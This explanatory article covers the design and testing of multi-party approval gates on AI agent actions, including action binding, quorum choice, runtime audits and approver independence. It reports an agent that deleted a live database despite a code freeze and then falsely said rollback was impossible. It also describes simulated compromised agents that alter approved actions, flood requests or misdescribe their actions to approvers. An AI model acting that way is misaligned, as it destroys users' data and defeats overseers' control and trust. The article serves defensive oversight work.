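# Testing multi-party approval gates on AI actions

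## What a multi-party approval gate is and what it must guarantee

A multi-party approval gate holds back an action by an AI system until two or more people have approved it. Operators put such gates in front of actions that can do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending money or changing who has access to a system. Most of the time nobody tries to get past the gate, so a broken one can look the same as a working one for months unless operators test it, which they do on a schedule. Even if the gate refuses every improper request in a test, some other route may still let an action through without the required approvals.

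### A request to delete a database

An AI agent runs a company's production systems, which its customers depend on. It finds that no program has read a database called billing-archive for months, and proposes deleting it to save storage. Company rules require two of three named engineers (Ines, Tomas and Ruth) to approve any such deletion. The agent is the *requester*, the person or AI agent that proposes an action. The engineers are the *approvers*, the parties whose approval the gate counts. The rule that any two of the three must approve is a *quorum*, written k-of-n, so this is a 2-of-3 gate.

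UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database holding records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent that the code was frozen, but the freeze existed only in the prompt. The agent's credentials worked on the live system, and no human saw the exact command before it ran.

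With a gate in place, software first checks the proposed deletion against a list of rules and finds that it needs two approvals. This decision should follow fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same material as the agent is a poor judge of risk. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, warns that hostile text in that material could lead the model to mark the request as low-risk. The gate then holds the deletion and notifies the engineers. Ines approves, and Tomas approves an hour later. Their two approvals make a quorum, so the gate doesn't need one from Ruth, who is on a plane.

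Products differ in what happens after approval. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, the operation runs automatically with the requester's permissions. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the data platform requires the requester to send the exact same statement again within three days, and runs it only if it matches the approved request. Either way, a log should record who asked, who approved, when, and what ran. The UT Austin slides add a check of that record against the database itself, since an agent's own report is not evidence. For example, the Replit agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

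If Tomas never answers, the gate should *fail closed*, meaning it should refuse the action when a part breaks or information is missing. AWS treats silence as a rejection and closes every request after 24 hours. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company agents, lets each organisation choose whether to terminate or hold a timed-out request, and neither choice runs the action. The best argument for this default comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which compares two kinds of mistake. A faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain, whereas one that lists what to forbid tends to let things through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

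### Controls that are easy to confuse with it

If Ines votes with both a password and a code, the gate still has only one approval, because a second authentication factor makes it more likely that the vote came from Ines but doesn't add a second person. In February 2026, AWS began to require a six-digit emailed code with every approval vote, so that the administrators of its login system could no longer reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name (AWS, 2026).

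Confirmation by one person is not enough either. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, the agent can show its user a proposed command and wait for a yes or no. This catches many of the agent's mistakes, but not those the user shares, and it doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the user's account.

Review after the fact comes too late for some actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents, lists it as one of three common kinds of oversight, along with approval before execution and alarms that halt the agent when a risk signal appears. Later review is fine for a draft document, but for billing-archive it helps only if a backup exists. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, enforces hard limits before or during execution and leaves softer ones to a later audit. In a simulated purchasing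 task, Besanson's agent broke no hard limits when the rules were exact, but violations increased with the errors when Besanson made the rules noisy or let enforcement fail. The task is synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence about real deployments, but the pattern is expected because a check before the action depends on accurate rules and reliable enforcement.

### Where the idea comes from

Two-person control originated in the protection of financial assets, according to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories. This use is older than the best-known example, in which two officers turn nuclear launch keys. Banks still use a version called the maker–checker rule, under which one employee enters a transaction and a different one authorises it.

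Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security under the name *separation of privilege*, crediting the observation to Roger Needham. If a lock needs two keys, different people can hold them, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson made *separation of duty* part of a formal model of commercial data systems. Users in their model can change protected data only through certified programs, and whoever certifies a program may not also run it. Clark and Wilson were partly concerned with protecting the rules themselves, because a person who can change the list of permissions doesn't need to break in. Snowflake and AWS follow the same logic by requiring approval for changes to the approval settings.

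The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this measure *dual authorization* and lists it as control AC-3(2) in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Two authorised individuals must approve a command before it executes. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety may need an immediate response. An older version of the catalogue, reproduced in the security company Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, applies the same measure to moving or deleting audit records. In the example, anyone who can erase the log can hide what happened to the database.

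In a bank, the maker–checker rule guarantees that two people are involved, but when an AI agent is the maker and an engineer is the checker, it guarantees only one. The payments company Stripe allows this arrangement. Under its *Set up two-party approvals*, an agent's access key counts as an actor independent of the account's administrator, so even a business with a single team member can set "two-party" approval for its agent. This is a useful control, but it amounts to confirmation by one person. The 2-of-3 gate on billing-archive needs two engineers besides the agent.

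### Which actions get a gate, and how many must agree

Current guidance calls for a human decision on deletion but differs on how many people must approve it. The UT Austin slides put "delete data" in their top tier, which requires two people or an emergency procedure. AWS recommends stricter approval for deletion than for small changes, but leaves each organisation to choose between one reviewer and several. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies, recommends approval by multiple agents for moderate stakes, with human approval added for high stakes. It lists the deletion of critical records as a point for human review, which a single engineer could provide. The agencies say more firmly that the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

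*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) relays the argument that a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can in effect approve their own by routing them through one another. Consensus among agents may still catch errors, but it is weak evidence that anyone independent agreed.

Products gate only the operations on their lists. Snowflake's gate became generally available on 4 August 2026, according to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026). Its list includes disabling multi-factor authentication, managing certain encryption keys, changing the guardrails on Snowflake's AI features, and changing the data-retention period, which determines how long deleted data stays recoverable. It does not include dropping a database. A company that wanted Ines and Tomas to approve the deletion of billing-archive would have to build that approval step itself.

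The designer also has to choose between all-of approval, where every named approver must agree, and any-of approval, where any k of a larger group are enough. Suppose each engineer answers in time 90% of the time, independently of the others. A 3-of-3 gate then reaches its quorum about 73% of the time, and a 2-of-3 gate about 97%. But the 2-of-3 gate is less secure. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling each engineer's account, the chance of controlling all three is one in a million, while the chance of controlling at least two is about three in ten thousand, because any of three pairs is enough. Real accounts are less independent than this, so the risk is higher for both gates.

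AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two approvals. It recommends setting the threshold below the total number of approvers, so that a request can pass without unanimous approval. The rule for rejecting a request is a separate choice. In Snowflake, a single rejection ends the request.

### The gate condition

What must the gate on billing-archive guarantee? The *gate condition* is this: no gated action executes unless k distinct, authorised people each approved that exact action and their approvals are still valid and unused. As a formula:

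$$
\forall e\ \exists S:\ |\{\mathrm{who}(p) : p \in S\}| \ge k\ \wedge\ \forall p \in S:\ \big[\mathrm{Auth}(\mathrm{who}(p), a_e) \wedge \mathrm{what}(p) = a_e \wedge \mathrm{Valid}(p, t_e) \wedge \mathrm{Unused}(p, t_e)\big]
$$

Here e is any execution of a gated action, a_e is the action, and t_e is the time it runs. S is a set of approvals. For each approval p in S, who(p) is the person who gave it and what(p) is the action they approved. Auth means the person may approve this action, Valid means the approval has not expired or been withdrawn, and Unused means no earlier execution has used it. In the example, k is 2 and Auth holds only for Ines, Tomas and Ruth.

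The easiest of the condition's four parts to overlook is the first, "for all e", which covers every execution, including those never submitted to the gate as requests. So *every route must be checked*. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when the normal checks may not be running. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) contains a proof that passing a task from agent to agent cannot remove an approval requirement. If any agent on the chain needs approval for the action, the whole chain does. The proof covers only calls that go through the paper's algorithm. Some systems also allow emergency overrides. NIST has a control for audited overrides, and Snowflake's support staff can intervene in an emergency. These overrides execute actions without k approvals, so the designer has to document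 them as exceptions or admit that the condition is false.

*Approvers must be distinct and authorised.* *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents agents may rely on, requires principal ≠ α(v), meaning that whoever publishes version v of a document cannot be its author, α(v). The check runs in the API, not the user interface, so a faulty or tampered client cannot skip it. Snowflake bars service accounts from approving, which keeps out agents that have their own accounts, but an agent that holds its operator's permissions is harder to exclude.

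*Each approver must have approved this exact action.* If Ines approved deleting billing-archive, her approval must not count towards deleting billing. The *binding* is the technical link between an approval and the action it covers.

*Approvals must be valid and used once.* How long they should last is a matter of judgement. The UT Austin slides use 15 minutes in their example, while Snowflake allows three days between approval and execution. Much can change in three days; for example, a program might have started reading billing-archive again.

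### Two ways to break it

A *bypass* occurs when a gated action is executed by a route on which the gate never checks for approvals. An *unauthorised joint approval* occurs when the gate counts a full quorum although fewer than k authorised people approved the action. This can happen when one person controls two accounts, or when the gate counts approvals given for a different deletion. Reusing approvals for a second deletion also counts, because the second deletion is a new action that nobody has approved.

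The two failures leave different traces. After a bypass, the database's own log shows a deletion for which the gate has no record, so comparing the two logs would expose it. After an unauthorised joint approval, the logs are consistent, showing a request, two approvals and a deletion. To find the fault, someone has to ask Ines and Tomas what they approved, or examine how the gate determined that both of them had responded. A test that submits a request with one approval and confirms that it is refused barely checks for either failure. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

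Even a gate that meets the condition may add less safety than its operators hope. The condition counts approvals, and Tomas can approve without reading. AWS warns that reviewers rubber-stamp actions when they are sent every one, or when they see a proposed action without its reasons or likely consequences. NIST's AC-3(2) requires only that the two individuals be authorised. A related control for system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, also requires both to have the skill to judge whether the change is correct. Coercion can also produce the required approvals. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, Pedersen recounts, the vault required two authorised people to open it, and robbers threatened the only two guards who held its keys and combinations until both gave in.

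## Tying each approval to the exact action

Suppose Ines and Tomas both approve deleting billing-archive, and the command that runs deletes billing, which customers use every day. Both approvals are genuine, but they don't protect billing, because neither engineer approved deleting it. Requiring Ruth's approval too wouldn't help, since a requester who can use two approvals for the wrong deletion can do the same with three.

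The binding is supposed to prevent this, but it can fail in two ways. The approvers may see a different action from the one that will run, or the gate may run a different action from the one they signed. Designers now know how to prevent the second failure, but making sure that people see what they are signing is harder.

### What an approval can cover

An approval can cover a session, a tool, a description or an exact action. If Ines approves an afternoon session for cleaning up storage, she approves every deletion the agent makes in that time. If she approves a tool, the agent may use the delete command on any database. If she approves a description the agent wrote, such as "remove the unused billing archive", nothing ensures that the command matches it. The command might name another database or skip the final backup that Ines assumed it would take. If she approves an exact action, her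 approval covers one command with all its arguments, such as deleting a specific database on the live system with a final backup.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured the difference in simulations of a compromised agent and its approver. When an approval covered a whole run or session, all four ways of changing or reusing an action after approval succeeded every time. All four failed against a gateway that tied the approval to the exact action. These results show that the software worked as designed, though they are true almost by definition.

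Broad approvals are popular because they save people from answering the same question repeatedly. The gateway offers a limited version, in which the approver can tick a box to allow similar actions later. Recipients, accounts and file paths must stay the same, and only some free text and an amount, up to a cap, may vary. Even with these limits, the option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70% against a simulated approver who approved 30% of requests without reading them, because a careless tick also approved the later actions. A gate on deleting databases shouldn't offer the option, since later deletions would reuse an approval given for an earlier one.

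### The payment rule

Payment regulators have already dealt with this problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets security rules for banks and other payment companies. When a customer authorises an online payment, the customer's credentials produce an authentication code. The code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either must invalidate it. The bank may accept the code only once. If a customer approves €200 to a hosting company, nobody can use the code to send €2,000 or to pay someone else.

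The regulation's term for this is *dynamic linking*, and it covers the display as well as the code. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and payee, and must protect the on-screen information from tampering throughout the process. Exemptions include payments of up to €30 (within cumulative limits) and payments to payees on a list the payer has set up. Changing that list requires full authentication, for the same reason that Snowflake and AWS require approval for changes to their approval settings.

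According to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the Council of the EU adopted its position on a proposed successor law on 29 October 2026, but Parliament has yet to vote on the text and it is not yet law.

Amount and payee are enough for most payments but not for most of what an agent does, such as deleting a database, which involves neither. Even when they apply, other details can matter. For a batch of payments, the regulation ties the code to the total and the list of payees, but not to how much each payee gets. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who saw only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the approver saw the full action. The difference came from details the approver was not shown, such as an extra recipient on an email.

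### From a request to a signed record

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that extends the payment rule to every argument of an action. It runs on a separate machine, between the agent and whatever the agent can affect. They designed it for a single approver, so suppose for now that Ines alone must approve the deletion of billing-archive.

The agent sends the gateway a proposed command and can include an explanation. The gateway turns the command into a *canonical record*, a standard format in which the same action always produces the same text. The record lists the tool, the type of effect, every argument, every target, the requesting agent and session, and the times of issue and expiry. It leaves out the agent's explanation. The gateway writes file paths out in full, puts email addresses in lower case, and refuses any argument it doesn't recognise.

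The gateway then computes a *digest* of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes:

$$
h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta))
$$

Δ is the record, JCS is a standard for writing data as text, and SHA256 is a widely used function that turns text of any length into 256 bits. The design relies on nobody being able to find two different records with the same digest.

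The standard format matters because two programs can write the same number differently. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also ties approvals to a digest, but it doesn't follow the standard for decimal numbers. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample numbers, and three would have produced a different digest in a program written in another language. The toolkit fails closed here, so a mismatch blocks a valid action rather than letting a wrong one through.

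Next, the gateway's own code draws a card from the record and shows it to Ines on her phone. The card lists every target in its title and marks invisible characters that could push part of a command off the screen. Two different records must never produce the same card. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box labelled untrusted.

If Ines approves, her phone signs a challenge, c, using a passkey (a private key that stays on the device):

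$$
c = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(\text{tag}, h, \text{id}, n, g))
$$

The tag identifies the protocol version, id is the number of this approval request, and n is a random value that the gateway uses once. The last field, g, is empty unless Ines ticked the box for similar actions. Because h is inside the challenge, her signature commits only to this record. Anyone with her public key can check the signature later without trusting the gateway's log.

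Finally, the gateway executes the record it stored at the start. The agent only ever holds an identifier for the request. If it resends the command with different arguments, the digests don't match and nothing runs. Snowflake's gate gets the same result by comparing the resubmitted statement with the approved one. Running the stored record is a little safer because the requester's second message can't affect what executes.

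The gateway needed about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about as long to verify a signature, not counting network delay or the time the person took. Kodathala and colleagues also proved in a formal model that the binding holds under stated assumptions, including that the page on the phone shows the card that belongs to the challenge. Ines has to rely on the page for this because the phone signs the challenge without displaying it.

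### Two approvers, one digest

With two approvers, the gate needs one more rule, which is that both must sign the same digest. It should run the record Δ only if

$$
\big|\{\, i : \mathrm{Verify}(pk_i, c_i, \sigma_i) \ \text{and}\ c_i \ \text{contains}\ h(\Delta) \,\}\big| \ge k
$$

where pk_i is the public key of approver i, σ_i is that person's signature, and c_i is the challenge they signed. Each approver gets a separate challenge with its own random value, but h must be the same in all of them. The formula counts keys, so it is only as good as the company's assurance that each key belongs to a different authorised person.

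The gate should build the record once and send the same one to both engineers. Records built separately would have different issue times, and therefore different digests, even if the deletion was the same. Comparing only the "important" fields would avoid this mismatch, but any field left out of the comparison could then change between the two approvals.

A corrected action also needs new approval. Suppose Tomas approves a command, and then Ines notices that it skips the final backup. If the agent adds the backup, the change creates a new record with a new digest, and Tomas has to approve again. This is annoying when the change is an obvious improvement, but a gate that carried approvals over to improved actions would need a way to decide what counts as an improvement, and the requester would try to influence that decision.

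A tester can check the rule by proposing two harmless actions, getting one approval for each, and confirming that neither runs. A gate that stores approvals by session or by requester may add the two approvals together and fail the test.

### What agent software does today

Most developers use the approval step in an *agent runtime* (the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools) instead of building a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these runtimes. They tested nine, using a stand-in for the language model so that the results wouldn't depend on the model's behaviour, and examined the code of the tenth.

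Eight approval mechanisms could be tested for binding, which means tying an approval to the exact action approved. To pass, a mechanism had to protect the approved arguments from changes by anyone who could resume the paused run or write to the storage holding it. Three passed, one passed partially and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it ties each approval to one set of arguments and won't resume the run if the arguments differ. Google's Agent Development Kit passed partially because it rejected every mismatched confirmation but didn't protect the stored run.

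In the four that failed, the runtime recorded that someone had approved but didn't compare the approved action with the one it was about to run. A tester can expose this fault by approving an action, changing one argument before it runs, and checking whether the runtime blocks it. All four would pass a test that only withholds approval and confirms that nothing happens.

One of the four runtimes also shows why testers should repeat this after every upgrade. An earlier report had listed the affected versions of that runtime, but Kodathala and colleagues found the same fault in two later releases, including the latest they tested. A company that upgraded because of the list would still have had the problem.

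The audit covers what each runtime does by default, and a careful team can add the missing checks. Kodathala and colleagues did not run closed products such as Claude Code and Cursor. Passing the audit doesn't mean that people see the right action. The software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, was among the three that passed, but its approval form shows whatever text the tool's server supplies. In a separate test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both went through once the user accepted.

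### Three signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole more than $1.4 billion from a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The wallet required three authorised people to sign each transaction, and three people signed this one. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how this happened. The signers used a web page run by the wallet's provider, Safe. The hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page, which still worked normally for everyone except Bybit. It appeared to show Bybit's signers a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet.

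The wallet checked three valid signatures against the transaction and ran exactly the transaction they covered, so the binding between signature and execution held. But no signer had knowingly approved that transaction, so this was an unauthorised joint approval. More signers would probably have made no difference, because all of them relied on the same page. That page was a *common cause*, a single weakness that defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

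Bybit's signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing keys and have their own screens, which in principle give an independent view of the transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device. Even if they had checked, they might not have noticed the alteration. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered requests would look on typical devices and found two similar blocks of unreadable data. The most important difference was in the field for the operation type, and Bybit had legitimately signed an operation of that unusual type a month earlier.

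A useful check would have been to compute the digest of the transfer that Bybit intended on a computer that didn't load Safe's page, and compare it with the digest on the signing device. A periodic test that submitted a transaction with only two signatures would have passed even on the day of the theft, because the wallet would have refused the transaction. Inspecting Bybit's own systems wouldn't have helped much either, since The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the early forensic work found no compromise there.

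Safe has since added a check on its server that each signature matches the proposed transaction. This would have caught the mismatch at Bybit, but whoever controls the page can still change what it displays. Rivas and colleagues suggest two stronger measures, both of which reduce what the signers have to understand. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only ordinary transfers, which a device can display in plain words, or an internal service that rejected any transaction outside a fixed policy.

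### Showing people the real action

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for agents that use a web browser. Approval prompts there often repeat the label on the button the agent is about to press. Whoever wrote the web page chose that label, so a button marked "Save draft" can send money. The card instead shows the recipient and amount from the form the browser will submit. It appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't change it.

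The page can still change after the user approves, so the browser reads the recipient and amount again as it sends the request, and stops if either differs from what the user approved. Kodathala's gateway doesn't need this step because it runs its own stored copy of the action. The browser's check also covers less than the gateway does. A deletion has no amount and usually no recipient, so a designer would have to add the database name and every other argument to the check. The browser card is also unsigned, so it leaves no proof of approval that an outsider could verify.

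Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 small scenarios with several language models as the agent. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with an approval prompt based on the page's labels, and 0% with the card. The first two figures suggest that an approval step adds almost no protection when an attacker can write the prompt. The 0% result is weaker evidence because the "user" was a program that denied every action the card flagged as high-risk. It shows that the card flagged the attacks or the final check stopped them, but not that a person would have noticed them.

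Kodathala and colleagues tested approvers that could make mistakes. They gave 15 language models from nine vendors the user's original task and an approval request, and asked each model whether to allow the action. Some agent products already use models this way, though a model's approval can't count towards a quorum of people. The test used 23 requests with something wrong and 11 harmless ones that looked a little suspicious. Each model saw the requests in different forms, including the agent's own description and the card the gateway generates from the record.

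The models caught 30% of the bad requests from the agent's description and 98% from the card, and every model did better with the card. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they read the description and refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients. For three of the eight kinds of deception, no model caught any case from the description, because the description contained no sign of the deception. Even a careful second approver reading the same text would have missed those cases.

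The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of these refusals resulted from the test's design, because Kodathala and colleagues had filled the messages with placeholder text that only the card displayed. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited that text, and without them the rate would have been about 2%. The harmless requests were also chosen as near misses, so the 16% doesn't estimate the rate for everyday requests. Some increase in refusals is still likely in real use, because the card shows approvers more details they could object to.

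No people took part in either study, and the card would help Ines and Tomas only if they read it. In a further simulation, an approver who checked the card against the task let through 3% of attacks in which the agent lied about its action, compared with 54% when the approver saw only the agent's description. An approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen let through 54% with or without the card. Removing the explanation from the card cut this to 5%. The language models did equally well with and without the explanation, but that is weak evidence of how a busy engineer would do. For a rare and irreversible action such as deleting a database, leaving the explanation off the approval card seems safer, and the agent can give its reasons elsewhere.

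### Second devices and floods of requests

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable difference between showing the approval card on a phone and showing it on the agent's own computer. The results were identical in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered the box for similar actions. However, none of the experiments tampered with the computer's display, so they couldn't have detected the main benefit of a separate device. The phone also provides the signature that outsiders can verify. For a gate with two approvers, I expect the number of devices to matter less than where their screens get their content. Bybit's signers, for example, had separate devices that all got their content from the same source.

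Binding an approval to an exact action doesn't stop an agent from asking repeatedly until someone approves by mistake. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven runtime mechanisms, none of which limited repeated requests. Their own gateway allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even with these limits, a flood of requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver, compared with 100% without them.

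They tested floods on only one approver, but a rough calculation suggests that binding helps more when two must approve. Suppose an agent sends ten bad requests, and each of three engineers independently has a 5% chance of approving each one by mistake. The chance that at least two engineers approve something is about 35%, which would be enough to pass a gate that added up approvals across requests. If both approvals must be for the same request, the chance falls to about 7%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because Tomas is more likely to approve a bad request if Ines has also mistaken it for a good one.

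## Who counts as a second approver

The gate on billing-archive should require approval from two different people, but software can only check that the approvals came from different accounts. When Ines's and Tomas's accounts both approve, the gate treats this as agreement between two engineers. But one person may control both accounts, or Tomas may have approved only because he saw that Ines had.

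"Two approvers" can therefore mean two accounts, two people or two independent judgements. Judgements are independent if one approver's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. The gate condition requires distinct people but not independent judgements, because no gate can check how someone made up their mind. Independence still matters, even when the threat is an attacker. If someone steals Ines's account, it's up to Tomas to stop the deletion, and he won't if he trusts whatever Ines approves.

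### Six hard cases

| Case | Distinct accounts? | Distinct people? | Independent judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with two accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Two people sharing one login | No | Yes | Possibly |
| A manager and a subordinate | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| An engineer approving their own agent's change | Yes | No, only one | No |
| Two agents approving each other | Yes | No people at all | Doubtful |
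| Two copies of one model | Usually | No people at all | Mostly not |

One person with two accounts can produce an unauthorised joint approval without meaning any harm. Many engineers have an everyday account and an administrator account, and whoever sets up the gate may enrol both. The gate should use the company's staff records to identify the person behind each account, and count each person once. To check this, a tester can enrol a volunteer under two accounts, have the volunteer approve a harmless action with both, and confirm that the gate counts one approval.

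Shared credentials cause a different problem. If Ines and Ruth both know the password to an account called ops-lead, nobody can tell which of them gave an approval from it. If Ines also has her own account, she can supply both approvals herself. Signing with a passkey on a phone makes sharing harder, though people still lend phones. None of this shows up in the logs, so a tester should ask the named approvers, soon after a real approval, whether they gave it.

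Approvals from a manager and a subordinate satisfy the gate condition if both people are authorised, but the subordinate may not feel free to refuse. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists junior nurses' reluctance to question a senior's work among the reasons that two-person checks fail in hospitals. A gate can hide the first vote until the second is in, which helps unless the manager has already told everyone which way to vote. A company could also bar approvers in the same reporting line, but a small team may then have nobody left who understands the database.

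Engineers commonly approve proposals from their own agents, and this is easy to miss. Suppose Ines told her agent to cut storage costs, and it proposed deleting billing-archive. If Ines and Tomas approve, the gate condition holds because two authorised people have approved. But Ines is partly reviewing her own work, so only Tomas is reviewing it independently. A stricter gate would treat whoever directs an agent as the author of its proposals, and bar authors from approving. This makes approvals harder to get, because with Ines excluded, Tomas and Ruth must both answer. If each engineer has a 90% chance of answering in time, the chance of a quorum falls from about 97% to 81%. Naming a fourth engineer would bring it back to 97%.

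When agents approve each other, the number of accounts means very little, because an agent can often create another agent. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a method for analysing who can do what in agent systems, distinguishes adding agents that can each act alone, which only copies authority, from adding an agent whose consent is also required, which increases the number of parties that must act together. It counts a language model that reviews requests as a separate party, which is reasonable for mapping permissions but doesn't measure how often the reviewer would disagree.

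In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can grant permissions to the agents below it but never to itself. This rules out the most direct form of self-approval, but it can't stop two agents from approving each other's requests. *L3M* also reserves some approvals for humans, as the gate condition does for every gated action, and agents can't get those approvals from each other.

### The European two-person rule

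The EU's AI Act has a rule on remote biometric identification systems that resembles a 2-of-n gate. Systems of this kind identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 5, bars an organisation using one from acting on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must be competent, trained and authorised to do this.

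The rule is narrow. It covers the example on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, in which a stadium searches its footage after an incident and compares the faces with a database. It doesn't cover an entrance camera that people step in front of to be let in, or a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. It also doesn't cover deleting databases, so the company that owns billing-archive can set its own rule.

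The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the most consequential uses. The exception applies only where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

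The rule requires two natural persons, so one person with two accounts fails, and so does any number of AI reviewers. A manager and a subordinate pass if both are competent. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the two people may work for the same organisation and that one may be the person operating the system. An operator who ran the search and already believes the match can therefore be one of the two.

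The word "separately" suggests independent judgement, but the logs can't establish it. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result, and under *Recital 73*, automatically recording the separate verifications in the logs could be enough. If nobody shares a login, two names and two times are good evidence that two people were involved, but they don't show whether the second person examined the faces before learning the first person's decision.

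### What dependence costs

Suppose each engineer misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The general formula is

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)
$$

where p is the chance that each engineer misses a bad request, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the engineers always miss the same requests. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the answer is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second engineer still prevents nearly half of the mistakes that one engineer would let through. But a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than fivefold. Once Ines has missed a bad request, Tomas misses it 55% of the time, not 10%.

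Ines and Tomas can miss the same bad requests even if they never talk to each other, because some requests are harder to spot. Suppose nine in ten bad requests are easy, and each engineer misses 5% of those, while one in ten is hard, and each misses 55%. Each engineer still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same 3.25% of bad requests, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Requiring approval from Ruth as well, with the same miss rates, lowers this to about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% under independence. Each added approver helps less than the one before, because the requests that get through are mostly the hard ones.

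The best-known evidence that people working separately can make the same mistakes comes from software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities independently wrote programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. This was partly because some parts of the problem were difficult, and different students made mistakes in the same places.

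The experiment used programs written by students, so it can't give a value of ρ for two engineers reading a deletion request. But it does make independence a poor default assumption, even for people who never see each other's work. To estimate ρ for its own approvers, a company needs enough requests it knows to be bad, such as planted ones, to observe both engineers missing the same request.

### Two nurses and one dose

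Hospitals have required two-person checks for decades, so there is much more evidence about them than about approval gates. In many children's wards, two nurses must check certain medicines before either gives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Observers noted whether the second nurse checked independently or was "primed", meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the check. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

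The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses did one about 94% of the time. Only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent, and nearly all the rest were primed. The required checks had no statistically significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took more than six minutes.

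Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether such checks work. But the result is evidence that a hospital can have a two-person rule and excellent compliance with it, yet almost no independent checking. Similarly, a gate could log two approvals for every deletion with almost no independent review. The results for optional double-checking were more encouraging. Nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more carefully when they have chosen to, but the study was observational, and the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways.

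*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing staff in children's units, traces primed checks to a rule that two nurses must sign. The units were short of staff and time, and sharing the information was a quick way to get the second signature. Some nurses also thought that repeated checks were pointless. One said of a dose that hadn't changed, "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao and colleagues add that responsibility can diffuse, with each nurse relying on the other to be careful.

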